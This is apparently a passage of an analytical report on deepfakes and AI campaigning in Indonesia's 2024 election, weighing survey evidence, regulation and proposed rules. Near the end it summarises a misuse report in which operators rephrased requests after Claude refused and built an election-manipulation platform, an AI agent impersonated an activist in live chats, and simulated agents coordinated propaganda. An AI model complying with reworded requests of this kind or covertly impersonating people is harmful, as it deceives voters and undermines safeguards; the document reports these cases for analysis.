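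Even the November ratings don't fully solve this problem for the Arabic video, because the clip was circulating by 9 November and the first interviews began on the 17th. Some respondents could have seen it, warmed to Prabowo and then told the interviewer they would vote for him. The Paloh recording doesn't have this problem, because it appeared in January.

The evidence for selective belief is much stronger for ordinary rumours and attacks than for the deepfakes. Muhtadi and Wihardja tested seven, including the false story that the communist party had groomed Ganjar for the presidency. For all seven, at least one candidate's supporters were significantly more or less likely to believe the claim, almost always in the direction that favoured their side. Exposure differed significantly for only two. These claims could also reach more people than the deepfakes did. Some 48% of respondents had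 heard that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run, about twice the share who had heard the Paloh recording.

Jalli and Wihardja write that people are more likely "to encounter and believe" deepfakes that favour their own candidate, which goes beyond these results. The November ratings give almost no support to the claim about encountering them. If the claim about belief were right, Prabowo's supporters should have been the most likely to believe the Arabic video, and they were not. Jalli and Wihardja also infer that such fakes could polarise society further. They may be right, but selective belief also limits what a fake can achieve, because a recording that makes Anies look weak can't take many votes from him if his supporters dismiss it.

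People who had finished upper secondary school or university were also less likely to believe either fake than people who had not finished primary school. This partly conflicts with Trajano and Jalli's warning against blaming less educated voters, but they are still right that highly educated people also fall for fakes.

### Could most people spot the fakes?

Jalli and Wihardja write that "60-75 per cent of total respondents could identify deepfake videos/audios", and conclude that such content "might still be rather rudimentary". The figure seems to be based on the share of people who answered "doubtful", which was 60.4% for the Arabic video and 68.4% for the Paloh recording. The 75% may come from the Suharto video, where fewer people believed the speech.

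People can doubt a clip without recognizing it as a deepfake. They might suspect clever editing or an impersonator, or be unsure and choose the cautious answer. Anyone who knew that Prabowo doesn't give speeches in Arabic could also doubt the video without noticing a flaw in it, so their doubt would reflect their knowledge of Prabowo, not the quality of the fake.

More seriously, the published questions include no genuine clip for comparison, so a respondent who doubted every political video would get full marks. If interviewers had also played a real recording of Prabowo and 60% of people had doubted it too, the claim that they could identify deepfakes would fail. Interviewers also warned people that some of the rumours they asked about were fake. If that warning came before the clips, it would have pushed people towards answering "doubtful".

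Selective belief is a reason to distrust the 60–75% figure. If people reject what hurts their candidate, some of the doubt about the Paloh recording came from loyalty to Anies, and the same people might reject a genuine recording just as quickly.

### Did the fakes change votes?

People can also believe a fake without changing their vote. A devout supporter of Anies could believe that Prabowo speaks good Arabic, think slightly better of him, and still vote for Anies. Many of those who believed the video were going to vote for Prabowo anyway.

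The Arabic video almost certainly did not decide the election. An estimated 5% of voters had seen it and believed it before the interview. Even if every one of them voted for Prabowo only because of the video, he would still have won about 53% of the vote without them. The estimate could be too low, but very few of the people who believed the video would have switched to him because of it.

The most direct research on votes is the 2025 ISEAS study by Wihardja, Muhtadi and Lee Sue-Ann, which uses the same survey. They found that exposure alone to disinformation or propaganda did not necessarily sway a candidate's committed supporters. Swing voters, who were undecided at first or only loosely attached to a candidate, were swayed when they changed their minds about "conspicuous election propaganda narratives", but not by a change in exposure alone.

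Those narratives are mostly not deepfakes, and they may be true. Muhtadi and Wihardja use "election propaganda" to mean claims that campaigns use to discredit an opponent, whether true or not. One of their examples is the charge of nepotism in the court ruling, and a voter who turned away from Prabowo after believing that charge was not necessarily deceived. The summary of the ISEAS study describes the impact of deepfakes only as "more nuanced and complex".

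It is also hard to tell whether a voter's belief or vote changed first, because two interviews usually show only that both changed. A swing voter who came to believe the nepotism charge between November and February may have left Prabowo because of it. Or the voter may already have switched to Anies for other reasons, such as his policies, which would have made them readier to believe bad things about Prabowo's ticket.

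An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show a fake to a random half of a sample, show the other half something neutral, and compare how the two groups intend to vote. They would have to tell participants the truth afterwards, and running the experiment days before an election would raise ethical problems.

### How common were election deepfakes?

At the August 2024 seminar, Jalli said that AI misinformation was not yet dominant in Southeast Asia. Another speaker, Masato Kajimoto, who teaches journalism at the University of Hong Kong, called for evidence of misinformation's effects. According to ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, he cited polarisation and existing prejudice as reasons people believe it.

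Worldwide counts published since then fit Jalli's description. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, searched for incidents of generative AI use in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It found 215 incidents across 80% of those countries (*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, 2025). Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them, foreign actors produced a fifth, and nearly half had no known source.

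The 215 incidents cover every reported political use of generative AI, honest or not, so CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* is wrong to describe them all as deepfake disinformation. IPIE classed 69% as harmful, but that figure reflects how the incidents were portrayed. IPIE (2025) accepts that the effect on any particular election "remains difficult to measure".

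Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections in 2024 for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They argue that political falsehoods mainly persuade people who already agree with them, so a larger supply changes little. The Indonesian results on ordinary rumours are consistent with this argument.

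Deepfakes were also a small part of the misinformation that fact-checkers dealt with. CIVICUS cites Meta's report that AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a US count in which crude edits made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

The global totals are certainly too low, because researchers built them largely from news reports. IPIE recorded 30 incidents in the United States. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, searched social media directly and gathered 231 deepfakes from around the American election, more than IPIE's total for the whole world. Indonesia's total is probably too low as well, since observers told Chen that the Suharto video was one of dozens of deepfakes in official party campaigns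 there. Counting incidents also ignores audience size, so the Suharto video, with 4.7 million views, counts the same as a clip hardly anyone watched.

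## Did the election make synthetic campaigning normal, and what rules did Jalli propose?

Jalli never writes that the 2024 election made synthetic campaigning normal. The closest statement is a forecast in the 2024 Fulcrum essay, where Jalli and Wihardja write that AI chatbots talking one-to-one with voters are "likely to become ubiquitous".

Synthetic campaigning seems to have been only partly normal in 2024. All three presidential campaigns used AI, so it was already an ordinary tool for campaign staff. But AI-made pictures met open resistance, and one campaign deliberately avoided them.

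### How widely did campaigns use AI?

Much of the campaigns' use of AI was mundane. According to Reuters, Anies's team launched a WhatsApp chatbot in January 2024 that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about his policies. Ganjar's party had a chatbot too, and his campaign used a dashboard that searched the internet, predicted talking points and alerted staff to what people were posting about him. Prabowo's camp released a chatbot in December 2023 but soon withdrew it because it gave the number of pillars in Indonesia's state ideology as seven instead of five.

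Candidates for the legislature also used AI. The consultant Yose Rizal told Reuters that he had sold his app's services to 700 of them, though Reuters could not confirm the sales. Candidates using the app, Pemilu.AI, listed some political priorities and chose the traits they wanted to project, most often "humble" and "religious". The app then combined population data with material from social media and news sites to write speeches, slogans and posts suited to the constituency. Even if Rizal's figure is right, 700 is a small fraction of the candidates for national and local seats.

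Supporters of these tools argue that they give legislative candidates custom campaign material that only major contenders could otherwise afford. This defence is reasonable, since someone running for a district council usually can't hire a speechwriter, and an app that drafts a decent speech about local roads does voters no obvious harm. But AI may not have made the contest more equal. Reuters judged that Prabowo gained the most from it, and he already had a 20-point lead in the polls and President Widodo's implicit backing.

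A television advertisement for Prabowo is a harder case. Indonesian rules ban children from appearing in political campaigns, and Chen reports that his party used AI-generated children to get round the ban. After watchdog groups complained, Prabowo's nephew Budisatrio Djiwandono, a party spokesman, said the technology was so advanced that the party could understand why some people mistook the children for real ones. The advertisement used no child actors, so it did no harm if the ban is meant only to protect them, but it defeated one of the ban's purposes if the ban is also meant to stop campaigns from using children to win sympathy.

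Prawira, Asy'ari and Alawi (2026), in *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024*, provide the best evidence that synthetic campaigning was not yet fully accepted. They analysed 124 pieces of campaign material and interviewed fewer than 20 people. They found that Anies's side paid human illustrators and presented this as respect for artists. Other people protested on X under #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images").

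Anies's campaign rejected AI pictures but accepted AI text. Its WhatsApp chatbot was generative AI, so Prawira and colleagues overstate when they write that he and his running mate did not use generative AI at all. The campaign's distinction between pictures and text may be a better sign of how far synthetic campaigning had become normal than any count of tools. Few people seem to have minded a chatbot that explained a manifesto, while pictures threatened illustrators' work and changed how a candidate looked. The study doesn't establish how many Indonesians shared the objection to AI pictures, and the candidate with the most of them won easily.

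### What rules applied?

In June 2023, the KPU said that regulating AI in the coming campaign was beyond its remit, as Suhenda (2023) reported in *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*. Campaigns could use AI as long as they broke no existing law. In the RSIS commentary, Trajano and Jalli found this "hands-off stance" surprising because deepfakes were already circulating.

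The communications ministry announced an AI ethics circular, but it was only guidance. Less than a week before the vote, Reuters reported that the government still had no binding rules on AI tools. Trajano and Jalli listed the circular among the countermeasures whose effects other countries could learn from. The ministry also warned technology companies and voters about deepfakes after several AI videos went viral, but watchdog groups told Chen that this was not enough.

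AI companies had stricter written rules than the Indonesian state. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI updated its policy to forbid any use of its technology for political campaigning, including to produce material aimed at particular groups of voters. But nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the AI tools used in the election ran on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. Rizal said that Pemilu.AI supported candidates' decisions and did not create campaigns, but that distinction is hard to maintain because the app writes slogans.

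A binding rule came only after the election. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer and the spokesman of a nonprofit that had criticised the Suharto video, asked the Constitutional Court to review several parts of the 2017 election law, including its definition of campaigning, which mentions a candidate's "self-image". On 2 January 2025 the Court partly agreed. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), "self-image" now means original and recent photos or images of the candidate that nobody has "excessively edited/manipulated" with the help of AI.

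The Court reasoned that such images could make voters like a candidate more on the basis of false information, which would violate their right to an honest election. But the ruling is narrow:

- It covers photos and images. Gugum also asked for limits on manipulated voices, and the Court did not grant them, so a candidate's own voice clone falls outside the ruling.
- It covers pictures of the candidates themselves. It would not have stopped the Suharto video, the AI-generated children or the faked recording of Anies being scolded.
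- It requires no label. Gugum had asked for a clearly readable notice on AI-altered material as a fallback. The Court replied that adding such requirements would amount to writing new law, and left the matter to lawmakers.
- The verdict sets no penalty and does not define "excessively".

The headline of the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's news report on the decision, *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), is therefore misleading. Light retouching with AI still seems to be legal.

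It is also unclear how the ruling applies to the cuddly cartoon. Taken literally, it would probably bar Prabowo from putting the cartoon on a billboard, because AI had drastically changed his appearance. He could reply that nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photo. The ban on AI manipulation would not cover the same cartoon drawn by hand, although its effect on voters might be identical. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto mention the ruling in the 2025 Fulcrum study as a response to concerns about authenticity, but do not discuss these gaps.

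### What did Jalli propose?

Jalli's proposals changed considerably over two years, and all of those below come from co-authored texts:

- **February 2024, with Trajano (RSIS):** detection tools that use local sources of information, public training in AI literacy in places such as libraries, and policy made jointly by officials, academics, companies, the media and the public. Trajano and Jalli also wanted governments to learn from past campaigns. They argued that the Philippines could have prevented the disinformation of its 2022 election, because the same tactics had appeared in 2016.
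- **Later in 2024, with Wihardja (Fulcrum):** mandatory labels on AI-generated political content, and rules for the whole chain from the "seeders" who create material to the "spreaders" who pass it on. Jalli and Wihardja also wanted to hold social media companies accountable and give researchers more access to their data and algorithms.
- **2025, with Ningtyas and Setianto (Fulcrum):** campaigns that openly acknowledge how they use AI and algorithms, better media and political literacy, and more forums where people can question candidates. They add that transparency alone is "insufficient".
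- **2026, with Wihardja (Fulcrum):** rules on how platforms are designed and make money, mandatory tests of how groups of AI agents interact, a network for reporting incidents across Southeast Asia, and a right to know when one is dealing with AI.

The earliest proposals mostly relied on voters and fact-checkers getting better at spotting fakes. Later ones gave more responsibility to campaigns, and then to platforms. In 2026, Jalli and Wihardja argued that regulators should shift their focus from content to "platform business models and designs that reward problematic content". This is a sensible response to the TikTok study, in which the reward for engagement explained much of how flattering clips spread. The change is also partly due to the subject, since the 2026 essay is about AI agents on social media and only partly about elections.

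The case for testing groups of agents rests mainly on a University of Southern California experiment in which researchers had simple AI agents act as influence operators on a simulated version of X. The agents coordinated, pushed shared messages and boosted one another's posts without human control, and one reasoned explicitly about helping its teammates. This is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but it doesn't show that real people would believe them. Jalli and Wihardja acknowledge that evidence of such propaganda in Southeast Asia "remains limited".

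Access to platform data is the most useful of these proposals for answering the questions that the Indonesian election left open. Surveys rely on people remembering whether they saw a clip, while TikTok and X have records of which accounts they showed it to, how long people watched and whether they shared it. If researchers could combine these records with survey answers, with the respondents' consent, they would have a far better idea of whether a deepfake reached undecided voters, though they still would not know why people voted as they did.

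### Would a label have changed anything?

Mandatory labels are the most concrete thing that Jalli and Wihardja asked for, and the 2024 election is a fairly discouraging test of them.

A label on the Prabowo cartoon would have told people only what they could already see, and nothing about his human rights record.

Reuters reports that the Suharto clips already carried a mark identifying them as AI-generated, yet 14.5% of respondents in the ISEAS–LSI survey believed the speech was authentic. Jalli and Wihardja do not say whether the version that interviewers showed carried the mark. If it did, the label failed with about one person in seven; otherwise, the survey provides no evidence about labels. Most respondents rejected the speech, many of them probably because they knew Suharto was dead.

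Labels would matter most for fakes like the recording about Anies, but whoever made it had good reason not to label it. A legal duty to label mainly binds people willing to identify themselves, such as parties and official campaign teams. Platforms could detect and label the rest, but they would need the detection tools from the first proposal, which Trajano and Jalli warned are "not foolproof". Voters who get used to labels may also trust anything unlabelled.

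A label would have done some good on the advertisement with the AI-generated children. An official party made the advertisement, viewers apparently thought the children were real, and a short notice would have corrected them.

A labelling rule is also easier to enforce fairly than a ban on falsehoods. An official only has to establish that AI made the material and that the label is missing, not whether a political claim is true or what its author intended. That is a good reason to have the rule, but the rule is modest and would not have affected the most effective part of Prabowo's image campaign.

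### The danger of vague laws

The proposal to regulate the whole chain from seeders to spreaders carries a bigger risk, because millions of ordinary people are spreaders. Jalli and Wihardja use the term "manipulated information" without defining it, and a broadly worded law against passing it on could apply to a student who shares a satirical deepfake of the president.

In *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia*, Jalli (2025) writes that neighbouring Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018 and an emergency ordinance of 2021 raised serious concerns about free expression because of their broad definitions and political use. Malaysia repealed both, but Jalli finds that similar problems persist under older laws, including the Sedition Act. Jalli concludes that careless government efforts to protect security and public order can encroach on democratic freedoms.

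In their 2024 essay, Jalli and Wihardja do not mention this danger or propose safeguards against it. Their later focus on platform design reduces it, since a rule about what a recommendation system may reward applies to a company and doesn't have to punish anyone for a post. Some danger remains because someone still has to decide which content is "problematic".

### Did the forecast of personalised persuasion come true?

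In 2024 Jalli and Wihardja predicted "hyper-personalised" political advertising. Campaigns would use data on voters and their psychological traits to send each voter deepfakes of candidates with tailored messages, and chatbots would adapt their personality to each voter while collecting more data. Indonesia has not held a presidential election since then, so the best test of the prediction so far comes from Malaysia.

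In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that it had shut down an account running a commercial platform for manipulating elections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build the software. It worked roughly like this:

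1. The operators loaded census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and used them to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.
2. They ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, which behaved like normal users for a while before joining in.
3. They set up a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, where AI rewrote real reporting and articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets under invented bylines.
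4. They fabricated dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

Claude refused some requests, and in at least one case identified a document as political defamation. The operators then reworded their requests and continued. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, but did not report that he or his office ordered them.

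This bears out part of the forecast, since someone did combine voter data with generative AI to target an electorate. But they targeted whole constituencies, each with tens of thousands of people. Pemilu.AI had offered tailoring at that level in Indonesia in 2024, openly and on behalf of named candidates. The operation also relied on fake crowds, and there was no sign of chatbots talking to individual voters.

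There is little evidence that the material persuaded anyone. Anthropic found it on several platforms but saw no sign that it had spread into communities of real users. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify that figure, and it came from a system built to inflate views.

The same report describes a case closer to the forecast. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI. So personalised AI persuasion exists, but this case didn't involve an election or Southeast Asia, and the report doesn't say whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

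The Malaysian case suggests that, of the 2026 proposals, a regional system for reporting incidents would be more useful than tests of interacting agents. The tests would probably not have caught the operation, because humans chose the targets and used AI mainly to build and run their tools. The operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The regulator denied any involvement (Utusan Malaysia, *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik*, 2026). On 18 November it was still asking Anthropic for details (The Star, *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation*, 2026), and five days later the inquiry had made no progress (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

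The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the youth wing of the Malaysian party MCA and the coalition Barisan Nasional responded to the operation by asking for a joint investigation and stronger laws against AI disinformation before the next general election. Jalli's warning about Malaysian speech laws applies here because the operation promoted a sitting prime minister and smeared an opponent, and the government would enforce any new law.

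### Indonesia prepares for 2029

Indonesian officials now treat AI as a regular part of elections, which is a sign of normalisation. In September 2026, Bawaslu, the agency that supervises elections, was training its staff to understand AI and deepfakes, and its member Lolly Suhenty called for clear regulation (Wisesa, 2026, *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI*). When Bawaslu launched the method for its index of election risks in November, it was looking at AI and the wider digital ecosystem as well as social media (Habibie, 2026, *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*).

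Okezone's *Hoaks Semakin Canggih di Era AI, Partai Perindo Dorong Deteksi Dini* (2026) reports that the Perindo party wants early detection of hoaxes before 2029. The article cites 2,119 hoaxes that the fact-checking group Mafindo recorded in the first half of 2024, almost as many as in the whole of 2023. Just under a third concerned the election. These totals do not separate AI-made hoaxes from the rest, so they are a reason to worry about hoaxes in general but a poor guide to how much AI added.

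*Bahaya Deepfake Intai Pemilu, Bawaslu Sulsel Siapkan Jerat Hukum Pengacau Berbasis AI* (Alfred, 2026) reports that Bawaslu's South Sulawesi office has been working out which existing laws it could use against AI content that might damage an election. That standard is loose enough that a harsh but accurate attack advertisement could meet it. A new statute could be more precise. Liputan6's *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI* (2026) lists AI among ten issues before the parliamentary committee on the election bill, which aims to finish a draft by the end of December 2026. Lawmakers could use the bill to add the rules on labels and cloned voices that the Constitutional Court declined to write.
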